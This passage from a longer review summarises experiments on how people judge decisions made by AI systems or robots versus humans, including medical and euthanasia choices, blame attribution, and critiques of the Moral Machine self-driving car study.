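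Another 201 people chose between the doctor and the computer alone. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did. But in the larger study, where each person rated only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75%. Both methods reflect situations that could arise, since a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system would compare the two directly, while a patient might meet only the computer.

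Familiarity also seems to matter. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, surveyed three groups of about 100 people on 18 decisions, from criminal sentencing to the distance a vehicle keeps from the one in front. In the two surveys that asked about familiarity, people were more willing to leave a decision to computers if they had heard of computers making it. The researchers then had 177 people read an article about kidney exchanges, which match patients with donors. Preferences moved towards computers by about half a point on a five-point scale. This shift occurred even among people whose article did not mention that computers already do this work or do it well, so it is unclear what changed their minds.

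Kramer and colleagues also told some participants that a human could override the computer. This made no significant difference in any of the three surveys. People may find a human veto less reassuring than the popularity of a doctor advised by a computer suggests.

### When a machine ends life support

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reported eight experiments with 5,837 participants. The researchers asked participants whether a decision was right, whereas Bigman and Gray had asked who should make it. In the basic story, set in 2051, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A human or robot doctor concludes that he will probably never wake up, and either turns off his life support or leaves it on.

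Among 628 English speakers, approval of turning off life support was 0.76 points lower on a seven-point scale when the robot did it than when the human did. Among 301 Czech speakers, the gap was 0.52. Judging by the margins of error, these gaps are roughly 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations, close to the surgery results in the table. Neither group judged the human and the robot significantly differently for leaving life support on, so the gap depended on which choice the machine made, as it did with forced medication.

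The amount of automation also mattered. In three further experiments, one party recommended what to do and another decided. Approval of turning off life support was highest when both were human and lowest when both were machines. The difference was 0.81 points in a Finnish sample and 1.04 and 0.63 in two English-speaking ones. In the first two of these experiments, approval was also higher when both were human than when an AI recommended and a human decided.

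People may welcome a machine as a second opinion but object when it replaces a human one. This could explain the apparent conflict with the popularity of the advised doctor in Bigman and Gray's study. The computer's advice in that study added to the doctor's own judgment, while the AI in the coma story took the place of a senior physician.

Laakasuo and colleagues also claim that the gap disappears when a conscious patient asks to die, but their evidence is weak. They gave 830 people a story about a terminally ill patient who is struggling to breathe and repeatedly asks for help. Overall, approval was 0.43 points higher for the human doctor. The abstract gives a lethal injection as an example of a case without a gap, but the paper reports a significant gap for medically assisted death. The only act without a significant gap was removing the respirator, where the estimate was 0.29, with a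 margin of error from −0.11 to 0.70. That range includes zero, but also the gap found among Czech speakers for the comatose patient. The gap did not vary significantly across the four acts in an overall test. In a follow-up comparison, only the gap for never starting treatment differed significantly from the average of the others.

Doubts about competence may explain part of the gap. When 1,089 people read about doctors with excellent or poor records, they approved similarly of an excellent robot and an excellent human for turning off life support. But they now approved of the robot 0.47 points less than the human for leaving it on, which no simple theory of the gap predicts. In the last experiment, which had no human doctor, approval was only 0.21 points higher when the AI could explain its method.

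Laakasuo and colleagues preregistered every study but describe the work as exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently. When they pooled the experiments that compared humans and robots, approval was lower for robots in general, and lower still when the decision was to end a life. This supports Bigman and Gray's basic finding but also shows that the particular decision matters.

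### Enforcing rules instead of making them

The machines in these stories make hard choices about people's lives and freedom. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited role, in which an AI checks that a company follows ethical rules set by somebody else, such as a ban on forced labour. In four experiments, participants responded more favourably when an AI did the checking than when a human executive did. For example, they were slightly more willing to buy the company's shoes (*d* = 0.26). But the human had an obvious motive to cheat, because participants had read about the financial temptation to relax the rules and, in most of the experiments, that executives' pay depended on profits.

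A fifth experiment, with 302 Americans, left out the executive and asked whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results. On a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI), the average was 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be and 46.9 for enforcing existing ones (p = 0.003). The second figure is about one standard error below the midpoint, so people had no clear preference on enforcement. Limiting the machine to enforcement reduced the preference for a human, but the evidence that people prefer an AI in this role comes from stories in which the human had a conflict of interest.

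Nyilasy and colleagues think the AI benefits because people suspect it of fewer ulterior motives, and a mediation analysis supported this. Their fourth experiment tested this directly by telling half of 601 participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit before ethics. If suspicion explains the AI's advantage, a bad record for both should have reduced it. The advantage was 0.30 points with the bad record and 0.32 without (p = 0.96 for the difference), yet the mediation analysis was again significant. The test was imperfect because participants still suspected the executive more than the AI. Even so, it shows that a mediation analysis can support an explanation that a direct test fails to confirm.

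People's reactions also depend on what the machine concludes. In three experiments with 804 participants, Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, described an AI that flags unusual patterns in officials' decisions, such as a loan manager rejecting an unusual number of same-sex couples or a judge often ruling against polluting companies. Participants were more willing to act on findings that fitted their politics. In the first experiment, participants with average views for this left-leaning sample were 0.59 standard deviations less willing to investigate after a finding that suited conservatives than after one that suited liberals. This difference shrank by 0.31 for each standard deviation further right a participant was. Effects on trust and perceived fairness were less consistent.

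Liu and Moore had no human auditor for comparison, and people may be just as partisan about human findings. But the results make it risky to interpret approval of a single AI verdict as approval of AI judges, because some of that approval is simply agreement with the verdict.

### Who gets the blame when harm follows

Someone who would rather not have a machine decide could still blame it less than they would blame a human, perhaps because it seems incapable of guilt. Some studies have found that people blame machines more than humans, some have found that they blame them less, and others have found about the same level of blame.

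In Zhang and colleagues' first trolley experiment, students blamed the AI more than the railway worker. Laakasuo and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Malle and others in which either a human pilot or an AI drone received an order to launch a missile that could harm bystanders. Participants blamed the AI less than the pilot for disobeying the order. They blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying, but blamed the AI equally for both.

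Meier and colleagues ran three studies with 628 participants and found that blame depended on broken norms to the same extent for humans and machines. In the scenarios, a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to harm on the road, in medicine or in a military operation. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other, whichever was the machine. With about 200 people each, though, the studies could easily have missed a small difference between human and machine.

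People may also blame a human for a machine's mistake. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024), Arnestad and colleagues found that observers held a person more responsible if the machine had a manual mode, even when the person had no time to use it. People still wanted the manual mode. A company that adds one to reassure its customers may also shift blame onto them.

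| Study | Whom participants judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, first experiment | One agent in a trolley dilemma | More blame for the AI |
| Malle and others, 2019 | One agent under military orders | Less blame for the AI when it disobeyed |
| Meier and colleagues | A human and a machine in the same event | Blame followed the broken norm |
| Arnestad and colleagues | A human using an autonomous machine | More blame for the human if a manual mode existed |

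These results may conflict less than they appear to. In a trolley dilemma, people disagree about what the agent should do, so their general feelings about machines can easily affect how much blame they assign. When an agent has clearly broken a rule, people may base their blame mostly on the violation. Orders affect blame differently, because a pilot who disobeys has failed in a duty to a commander, and people may not think a drone has such a duty.

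Who else is in the story also matters. A participant who can blame only the AI may assign it blame that would otherwise go to an operator or manufacturer. When Meier and colleagues gave participants a second target, blame for one reduced blame for the other. Seeing a human and a machine side by side may also encourage people to judge both by the same standard. These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in so many ways at once that comparing them can't show which is right.

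### The average across many studies

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison. It reviews 162 studies in which people interacted, or imagined interacting, with a machine or a human that performed equally well. Its meta-analysis averages 468 effect sizes from 146 of those studies.

On average, people held machines less responsible than humans for what happened. The difference was −0.51 on Hedges' *g*, a measure almost identical to Cohen's *d*, with a margin of error from −0.72 to −0.30. This estimate comes from only 12 of the studies, and their results varied considerably. About 82% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation.

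The disagreement may come from whether the interaction was real or imagined. In nine studies where participants imagined the interaction, the difference was −0.63. In three where they dealt with the machine or person directly, it was −0.19, and the margin of error included zero. But all the imagined interactions took place online and all the real ones in laboratories, so the setting could also explain the gap.

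A meta-analysis can mislead if researchers publish mainly the studies that found a difference. Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of this, such as small studies reporting unusually large effects, and concluded that the risk was minimal. But with only 12 studies on responsibility, such checks can easily miss a problem.

The average is also compatible with the studies that found more blame for machines, because it measures something different. Zhou and colleagues combined blame for bad outcomes with credit for good ones, so the average falls when a machine gets little credit for a success as well as when it gets little blame for a failure. They also excluded studies in which participants only observe. Someone whose own partner has made a mistake may want to avoid taking the blame, a motive that people reading about a stranger's car crash don't have.

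## Does the Moral Machine show what people want self-driving cars to do?

Most of the experiments described so far had between a hundred and about a thousand participants, while the Moral Machine had 2.3 million. The website, where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail, measured their choices very precisely. But people who must choose between two deaths may dislike both options. When other researchers let participants say that a car should ignore the victims' gender or social status, most did. For age, the result depends on how researchers phrase the option.

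### Thirteen crashes

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that the site collected between June 2016 and December 2017. People in 233 countries and territories made these decisions, in ten languages. The sample was self-selected, since the players had chosen to visit the site.

Each screen shows two pictures of the same accident, one where the car stays on course and one where it swerves. Each outcome kills a group of one to five characters. The player reads "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on a picture. This is a forced choice, meaning the player can't answer "neither" or "treat both alike". In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy inside the car.

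A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six features of the characters, with two dilemmas per feature: species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The thirteenth is entirely random. Each dilemma also varies three features of the situation at random: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine features and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

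Researchers can learn little about a player's reasons from a single answer. Someone who saves the family in the car may want to protect the boy, punish the jaywalkers or put passengers first. But the site mixes these features at random, so researchers can use a method called conjoint analysis to separate the influence of each feature over millions of answers.

### How to read the results

The usual measure in conjoint analysis is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). Here it is the change in the probability that players spare a group when one of its features changes, averaged over all the other features. For age, the definition in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) becomes:

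AMCE = E[ Ȳ(young, *a*) − Ȳ(old, *a*) ]

In this formula, *a* is one combination of the other features, Ȳ is the share of players who would spare a group with that age and those features, and E is the average over all combinations.

Awad and colleagues' result for age was 0.49, meaning players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. In the dilemmas that test age, players must spare either a young group or an old one, so the two probabilities add up to 100%. Players therefore spared the young 74.5% of the time and the old 25.5%.

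*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. The last column of the table shows them converted in the same way, except for two features on which the groups did not always differ.

| What players favoured | AMCE | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 74.5% |
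| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | – |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | – |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Awad and colleagues suggested that the three strongest preferences could serve as "building blocks" for discussions of machine ethics, though they warned policymakers not to treat the data as decisive. The sample was so large that the margin of error for age is less than a fifth of a percentage point. That precision applies to the average choice in this game, and adding more players would not clarify what the average means.

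### What an average can hide

An AMCE averages over people as well as over dilemmas, so it is not the share of people who want a rule. Suppose that 80% of people want cars to ignore age and choose at random when forced, while the other 20% always spare the young:

- Young spared: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60
- Old spared: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40
- AMCE: 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

This looks like a clear preference for the young, larger than the effects the Moral Machine found for gender and fitness, but four out of five people reject the rule.

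The real figure of 0.49 also fits very different populations. It could be that 74.5% of players always spare the young and the rest always spare the old, or that 49% always spare the young and 51% choose at random, in which case most players have no preference about age. If every player counts equally, at least 49% must lean towards the young when forced to choose, because no one can favour the young by more than 100 percentage points. But the figure doesn't set a minimum for how many want cars to take age into account.

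Looking at players one at a time would not help much, because each session has only two dilemmas designed to test age. Someone who decides by tossing a coin will spare the young in both a quarter of the time, and will then look the same as someone who always spares the young.

Political scientists have the same problem when they use conjoint experiments to study elections. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) point out in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that researchers often interpret the results as majority preferences, although an AMCE can indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers. This can happen when a minority feels strongly and the majority does not. Suppose 60% of people slightly favour passengers and spare them in 55% of dilemmas, while the other 40% strongly favour pedestrians and spare them in 90%. Pedestrians then survive 63% of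 the time, and the AMCE is 0.26 in their favour, even though most people lean towards passengers.

Some researchers prefer to report marginal means, which are average shares like the 74.5% for the young. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 14,239 people about AI regulation, reports marginal means in its main text and AMCEs in a supplement. Marginal means are easier to read than AMCEs, but they have the same limitation because they also average over people.

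Small effects are easy to misread too. According to *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022), an AMCE near zero shows only that a feature has little effect on average. The 0.06 for staying on course could average out two large groups of players with opposite views, or dilemmas where the feature matters a great deal and others where it doesn't.

Awad and colleagues checked for some opposing groups among the 492,921 players who filled in an optional survey. They split these players by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and each time both halves leaned the same way on average. For example, men and women both spared women more often. A hidden conflict between such groups is therefore unlikely, but the results don't show how many people in each group would rather have the car ignore a feature such as gender.

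The AMCE is still useful for some questions. In an election, it estimates how many percentage points of the vote a candidate gains from a trait, and strong feelings should count because voters weigh many traits at once. In the Moral Machine, it shows how much age matters when people weigh it against the number of lives, lawfulness and the other factors. It does not show whether people think cars should consider age at all, because the site's dilemmas did not include that question.

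### An option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked people directly what they want self-driving cars to do. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, with samples designed to resemble each population in age, gender and ethnicity. The 2,352 who remained after exclusions for failed attention checks answered eight questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's features except species.

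One group of 1,129 people chose between two answers to each question, such as killing children to save elderly people or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". People given only two answers favoured the same groups as the Moral Machine's players did. When equal treatment was an option, it was the most popular answer for every feature except the number of lives.

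Bigman and Gray realised that the third answer might be attractive because it did not mention killing. In a second experiment, with 843 Americans, they reworded it as deciding "who to kill and who to save without considering" the feature. The table shows the results for three of the features.

| Feature | Forced choice | "Treat equally" | "Without considering" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
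| Age | 96.1% save the young | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Number | 99.6% save more people | 39.7% | 17.9% |

(A supplementary table for the second experiment swaps the figures for saving more and fewer people. Bigman confirmed the mistake to Paulo and his co-authors, and the table above uses the corrected reading.)

In the second experiment, 88.8% also wanted cars to ignore fitness and 84.7% wanted them to ignore social status, but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

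The forced choices are more misleading than the coin-toss example suggests. If everyone who wanted equal treatment had chosen at random when forced, about half of the first group would have saved women, and about 61% would have saved the young. The actual figures were 87.7% and 96.1%. Many people who do not want a car to consider gender evidently still save the woman if they have to choose, so a forced choice can produce near-unanimous support for a rule that hardly anyone wants.

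Bigman and Gray say their forced-choice results closely match the Moral Machine's. The results agree in direction but not in size, since the Moral Machine's players spared women in only about 56% of choices. One likely reason is that Bigman and Gray's question mentioned only gender, whereas the players could decide on other grounds.

In a third experiment, 993 Americans chose between two kinds of car. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people had to accept or reject the personal features all together. Someone who wants to protect children but objects to ranking people by status would have to reject the second car.

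### The reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, the Moral Machine team, responded in the same issue of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They agreed that the method can affect the result and that players had no explicit way to ask for equal treatment, but argued that players could still ignore a feature. Each dilemma involved at least two moral considerations, so someone who thought age should not count could decide on another basis. If millions of players had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero, but it was the third largest of the nine effects.

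This is good evidence that the forced choice alone doesn't explain the age result. The small effect for gender also suggests that many players ignored gender. But an effect can be well above zero even when most people want cars to ignore the feature, as the 80/20 example shows. People who would like cars to ignore age may also use it when they have to pick a victim, as many of Bigman and Gray's participants apparently did.

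Awad and colleagues also argued that direct questions about policy have their own problems. Participants may give the answer that sounds respectable or that they think the researchers want, and small changes in wording can alter the results. The original third option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Even the milder change in the second experiment reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

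Some of that drop may have occurred because the second experiment used a different group of people, recruited through Mechanical Turk. But the criticism is convincing for the number of lives. "Treat the lives of both groups equally" can mean that every life counts the same, which is a reason to save the larger group. Once the option made clear that the car would ignore the numbers, fewer than one in five people chose it. The criticism weakens the results for gender, fitness and status much less, because more than 80% still wanted the car to ignore the feature in each case.

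The reply also reported unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 dilemmas, players who agreed to help explain their decisions saw a slider for each feature. The one for age ran from a baby to an elderly person, and players could put it in the middle to express a preference for equality. Of the players who saw the sliders, 585,531 (more than 99%) moved at least one.

The most common slider position was the middle for fitness, gender, passengers and staying on course, but not for species, number, age and lawfulness. The sliders clearly contradicted the dilemmas only on social status. Players had tended to save people of higher status in the dilemmas, but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues concluded that the dilemmas may have revealed a bias that the players would not want cars to act on.

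Each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices, which could bias the answer. Paulo and colleagues suggest in their 2024 chapter that players may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at players who had moved a given slider, but those players may still not have moved it far enough. The middle position also had no label, so some players may not have realised that it meant equal treatment.

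Still, the starting positions cannot easily explain the whole pattern. Lawfulness and status had the same AMCE in the dilemmas, 0.35, so their sliders should have started in similar places on average. Players then tended to correct the status slider but not the lawfulness slider. They seem to have viewed the two differently, which the forced choices did not reveal.

Awad and colleagues concluded that both methods are informative. The dilemmas measure how much weight people give to competing considerations, and direct questions let people reject a consideration altogether. The two methods may reveal different parts of one stable set of preferences, or people may not have settled preferences yet. On status, Bigman and Gray were right, and their critics largely conceded the point. On gender and fitness, the two sides disagreed less than the exchange suggests, because the Moral Machine had found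 only weak preferences. They disagreed mainly about age.

### What does "equally" mean?

Treating people equally doesn't determine where a car with failed brakes should go. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore separate impartiality, which means ignoring personal characteristics, from the rule that decides what the car does. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can swerve only into a man. Staying on course and choosing at random both ignore gender, but the woman dies if the car stays on course, while each person has an even chance of dying if it chooses at random.

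Sometimes a self-driving car would need more than one rule. For example, a car might be about to hit a mother and her child, killing both if it stays on course but only one if it swerves left or right. A car programmed never to swerve would kill both. A car programmed to save as many lives as possible would swerve, but it would need a second rule to choose the direction, such as picking left or right at random.

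In a preregistered experiment with 102 people, Paulo and colleagues tested three impartial rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. Each participant judged all three rules in dilemmas about gender, status and age. The third option now specified who would die; for example, cars would alternate between killing the doctor and killing the homeless person.

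Participants chose the impartial option 89.5% of the time for gender and 73.5% for status, but only 41.2% for age, where they otherwise preferred to save the young. Staying on course was the most popular rule, at 76.1% across the three dilemmas, followed by choosing at random (67.0%) and alternating (61.1%).

Support for ignoring age has been 77%, 61% and 41% in three experiments. The participants, format and wording all differed, so the decline is not due to wording alone. The last experiment had only 102 people, which gives a margin of error of up to about ten points, so opinion could be evenly split. But Bigman worked on all three experiments, and the latest one weakens his earlier conclusion about age. There is good evidence that most people in these samples want cars to ignore gender and status, but no comparable evidence of a majority for or against ignoring age.

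People may also feel differently about a rule when they think about its victims. Paulo and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara in which participants were outraged by cars programmed to kill a particular social group, even one they did not favour. They were less outraged by cars that chose at random. So someone who saves the child in a dilemma might still be angry at a manufacturer that programs its cars to kill old people.

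### Certain deaths and ambiguous figures

Every outcome in the Moral Machine is certain, and the car always identifies the people in front of it correctly. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is technologically unrealistic but say it was necessary to keep the project manageable. A real car would have to deal with probabilities. Suppose that staying on course carries a 10% chance of killing three pedestrians and swerving carries a 30% chance of killing one passenger. The expected number of deaths is 0.3 either way, and the Moral Machine doesn't show which risk people would prefer. Players also never had to consider that a car might misidentify a short adult as a child, a possibility that could make a rule favouring children less attractive.

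Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, also object that the project did not control for the order of the dilemmas, which can change people's answers. They add that some of the figures are ambiguous. When one of them asked relatives to play, some thought a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor and others thought it was a patient, so they made different choices.

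The 2018 paper had already addressed both points. Its results were stable regardless of the order of the dilemmas or the side of the screen on which each outcome appeared. Among players who chose to click a button and read a description of the characters, the effects were in the same direction but larger, so ambiguous pictures probably made the published effects too small. This is not a perfect test, because those players may simply have been more careful, but confusion about the characters is unlikely to have created the main preferences.

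More broadly, Furey and Hill object that the project shows people only a narrow range of cases, which encourage them to think that saving the most lives is all that matters. They would add cases in which the larger group can be saved only by killing the driver's own children, or in which a car must hit either a passenger wearing a seat belt or one without. They think it would be wrong to hit the passenger wearing the belt just because they are more likely to survive.

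The complaint is overstated, because players also gave considerable weight to age and to whether pedestrians obeyed the law. But the dilemmas never varied the relationship between the player and the victims, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. They say their earlier work found no strong effect of such relationships.

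## How much do the answers change with the wording of the story?

Participants gave different answers about self-driving cars when they had an option to treat people equally, and fewer approved of diverting the mine train when the story mentioned the robot's programmers. Other changes have reversed a result. Researchers changed a morally relevant fact in some experiments, such as who caused an accident, and only the phrasing or the robot's appearance in others. Most experiments on machine decisions use one story or a handful, so their findings may hold only for those stories and not for machine decisions in general.

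### Two drunk boaters and a fisherman

*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments based on one basic story. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water and drift apart. A human lifeguard or a rescue robot has time to save either the fisherman or the two who caused the crash. Unlike the repairman at the switch, the rescuer has to act either way, so a dislike of idle robots can't affect the answers. In seven of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned a total of 3,752 people to different versions. About 19,000 people answered the other, a web survey run with Finland's public broadcaster.

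In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated their approval on a seven-point scale. They approved of the robot about one point more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the two drunk boaters. The difference for the human lifeguard was 0.31 points, which was not significant. Results from the mine train story had suggested that people want robots, more than humans, to save the larger number, but these participants preferred the robot that saved fewer.

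The web survey's questions were only about a robot. Saving the fisherman scored 6.32 out of 7, and saving the drunk boaters scored 2.94. In a second version, the only change was that a motor fault caused the crash and nobody was drunk. Saving the fisherman then scored 4.93 and saving the other two scored 5.10, a slight preference for saving two people. Everyone saw the drunk version first, which may have influenced their second set of answers. But a later experiment, which randomly assigned 915 people, also found that they preferred the rescuer to save two when all three victims were equally guilty or equally innocent.

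Guilt therefore has a large effect on what people think of a rescue, whoever carries it out. The difference between people's ratings of humans and robots is much smaller and less stable. The table shows this difference for the three largest randomised experiments, in points on a seven-point acceptability scale. A minus sign means that people found the decision less acceptable from the robot.

| What the rescuer did | Participants | Robot minus human |
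|---|---|---|
| Saved one drunk fisherman, left two sober boaters | 912 English speakers | −0.69 |
| The same | 811 Czech speakers | −0.76 |
| Saved two drunk boaters, left one sober fisherman | 912 English speakers | −0.06 (not significant) |
| The same | 811 Czech speakers | −0.40 |
| Saved one, left two, with all drunk or all sober | 915 English speakers | −0.49 |
| Saved two, left one, with all drunk or all sober | 915 English speakers | −0.05 (not significant) |

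The third row does not fit well with the original finding. The early experiments, with about 670 participants in total, suggested that people object more strongly when a robot saves the guilty pair than when a human does. A larger sample of English speakers in the later experiments did not judge the robot any differently from the human for that choice. The comparison is not exact, because the later experiments used a different questionnaire and asked each participant to judge both possible rescues.

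The researchers pooled their randomised experiments and found that people judged the robot more harshly than the human for saving the guilty (*g* = −0.29), but the difference for saving the innocent was not significant (−0.06). They concluded that a robot loses more approval than a human when it breaks whichever moral norm stands out most in the story. If so, people will seem to oppose utilitarian robots when guilt stands out in the story and to favour them when only the numbers differ.

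### Fairness, welfare and using someone as a means

In *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025), Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff tested a different conflict, between fairness and total welfare, using stories about dividing a scarce resource. A hospital with too little of a drug, for instance, could hold a lottery, which gives every patient the same chance, or treat the patients who would benefit most. According to Chen and Xie, people more often wanted the decision-maker to choose fairness when it was an AI than when it was a human.

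Chen and Xie also describe a 2023 study by Chu and Liu with the opposite result. In dilemmas where saving the others requires using the victim as an instrument, more participants thought that a robot should make the sacrifice than thought a human should. (Scheutz and Malle had found no such difference with their reworded mine story, though they asked about wrongness.) In both studies, one option produces the best total outcome. People were more inclined to want that option from a machine than from a human in one study and less inclined in the other. The common claim that people expect machines to be more utilitarian than humans is therefore true for only some stories.

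### What the text says about the agent's mind

People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good, which psychologists call the side-effect effect. *Intention judgments are not a reliable measure of intuitive preferences* (Quillien, 2025) discusses a story about an editor who publishes an article only to sell newspapers, knowing it will also change how many people believe in God. Participants were slightly more likely to say the editor intended the change when the article reduced belief than when it increased belief.

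*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments testing whether people judge robots in the same way as humans. In the stories, a robot's or a human's action has good or bad consequences. At first, the stories contained mentalistic language, meaning words that attribute mental states to the agent. Participants then rated the robot as more morally responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but no more intentional. They rated the human higher on both scales when the consequences were bad.

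When the researchers then removed the language about mental states and clarified the question about moral responsibility, the asymmetry reversed. Participants now attributed more intention and more praise to actions with good consequences, for both robots and humans. The researchers suggest that readers choose a charitable explanation when the text no longer mentions a guilty state of mind.

Some of the reversal may come from clarifying the question about responsibility. "Responsible" can mean deserving blame or deserving credit, and people who think of blame will give higher ratings after a bad outcome. This does not easily explain the change in the intention ratings, because the researchers report clarifying only the responsibility question. The removed words also affected the comparison between agents. With the original text, people rated bad outcomes as more intentional than good ones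 only when a human caused them, so a researcher who stopped there would have reported a difference between humans and robots. With the revised text, the intention ratings followed the same pattern for both.

Changing the question can matter as much as changing the story. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, participants in the United States, Japan and Germany judged an action by either a human or a robot pilot. The type of pilot did not significantly affect how wrong the action seemed (p = 0.21), but it considerably affected how morally responsible the pilot seemed (*d* = 0.62 in the American sample and larger in the other two).

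A few words about what a machine can do also affect how people judge it. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, 625 British participants read nine stories about "Alice", who, for example, digs through a hidden grave or rejects minority applicants to a university. Alice was either a human or one of four machines, described as more or less able to plan and act, and more or less able to feel. The researchers estimated how strongly perceived harm and intention predicted how wrong each action seemed, with all ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When an action seemed wholly unintentional, raising perceived harm from 0 to 1 added 0.33 to wrongness if Alice was a machine and 0.20 if she was human. When it seemed fully intentional, the figures were closer, at 0.49 and 0.43.

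Describing the machine as better able to plan and act made judgments of it more like judgments of the human, but describing it as able to feel did not. Participants who read only "a robot" or "an AI" have to imagine its abilities themselves. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* reports that emotional information about a robot can make it seem more intentional, so background details may change the answers even when they don't describe the robot's abilities.

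### The robot's face

Robots that look almost human make many people uneasy, which is called the uncanny valley effect. In *Moral Uncanny Valley*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021) tested whether this effect extends to moral judgment. In the first of their two experiments, 150 people at a public library in Finland read three trolley-type dilemmas next to a picture of the agent who made the decision. The picture showed a man, Honda's Asimo robot, an android from the film *I, Robot*, or that android's face blended with a man's. Participants rated decisions by the two creepier agents, the android and the blended face, as less moral than the same decisions by the man or Asimo (p = 0.02).

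With two possible decisions and four agents, the experiment had only about 19 people per version. The follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, had 624 participants in ten versions and used full-body pictures of a human and four robots. Appearance had no significant effect overall (p = 0.17), but its effect depended on the decision (p = 0.03). The creepier robots received less approval for sacrificing someone and more for refusing to. The 2021 paper had reported no such dependence. This pattern did not appear in a second follow-up experiment, which replaced the realistic pictures with simple symbols of a face.

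This leaves the narrower claim that realistic pictures of creepy robots lower approval of sacrificial decisions in particular. Even this conflicts with the 2016 mine train studies, in which Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people judge a humanoid robot much as they judge a human. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* points out that the 2016 studies used a milder dilemma, with a switch, and showed whole bodies, while the 2021 experiments showed faces. Either difference might explain the conflict, but no one has yet varied them separately.

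The rescue experiments show that the effects of a robot's appearance and its ability can be hard to separate. In one experiment, 186 people read about an android with human-like independent thought, a floating drone that only followed its program, or a human. Only the android lost approval for saving the guilty pair. In the next experiment, with 266 people, the researchers swapped the robots' abilities, so that the drone was intelligent and the android followed a simple program. Participants approved of both robots less for saving the guilty pair than for saving the fisherman. Intelligence apparently mattered for the drone, but the android lost approval with or without it.

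### Rating a decision or a policy

Asking participants to rate a machine's decisions in a series of stories may give a different impression of public attitudes than asking what machines should be allowed to do. *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021) compared the two methods in an experiment run from Hiroshima University in several countries.

For the indirect method, participants saw fifteen crashes in which a driver had already chosen to hit one group of people and spare another. Each group had one to three children, adults or seniors. Participants rated the driver's decision from one star to five. Some saw only human drivers, some only an AI, and some a mixture. They rated the AI's decisions no lower than the human drivers' decisions. For the direct method, each participant then rated their agreement with a statement about whether experienced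 drivers, or AI, should be allowed to make ethical decisions. Here, people were on average more negative about the AI.

Caro-Burnett and Kaneko think the direct question partly measures what people believe society wants. They tested this with three forms of the statement. In one they asked for an opinion, in another they told participants to separate their own view from society's, and in the third they asked only for society's view. If people were already reporting only their own preferences, the instruction to separate the two should have made no difference, but it changed the answers. The researchers conclude that the indirect method is the better measure of what individuals want.

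That does not follow, because the results are compatible even if everyone answered purely for themselves. The star ratings are about what the driver did, while the statement is about who should be allowed to decide.

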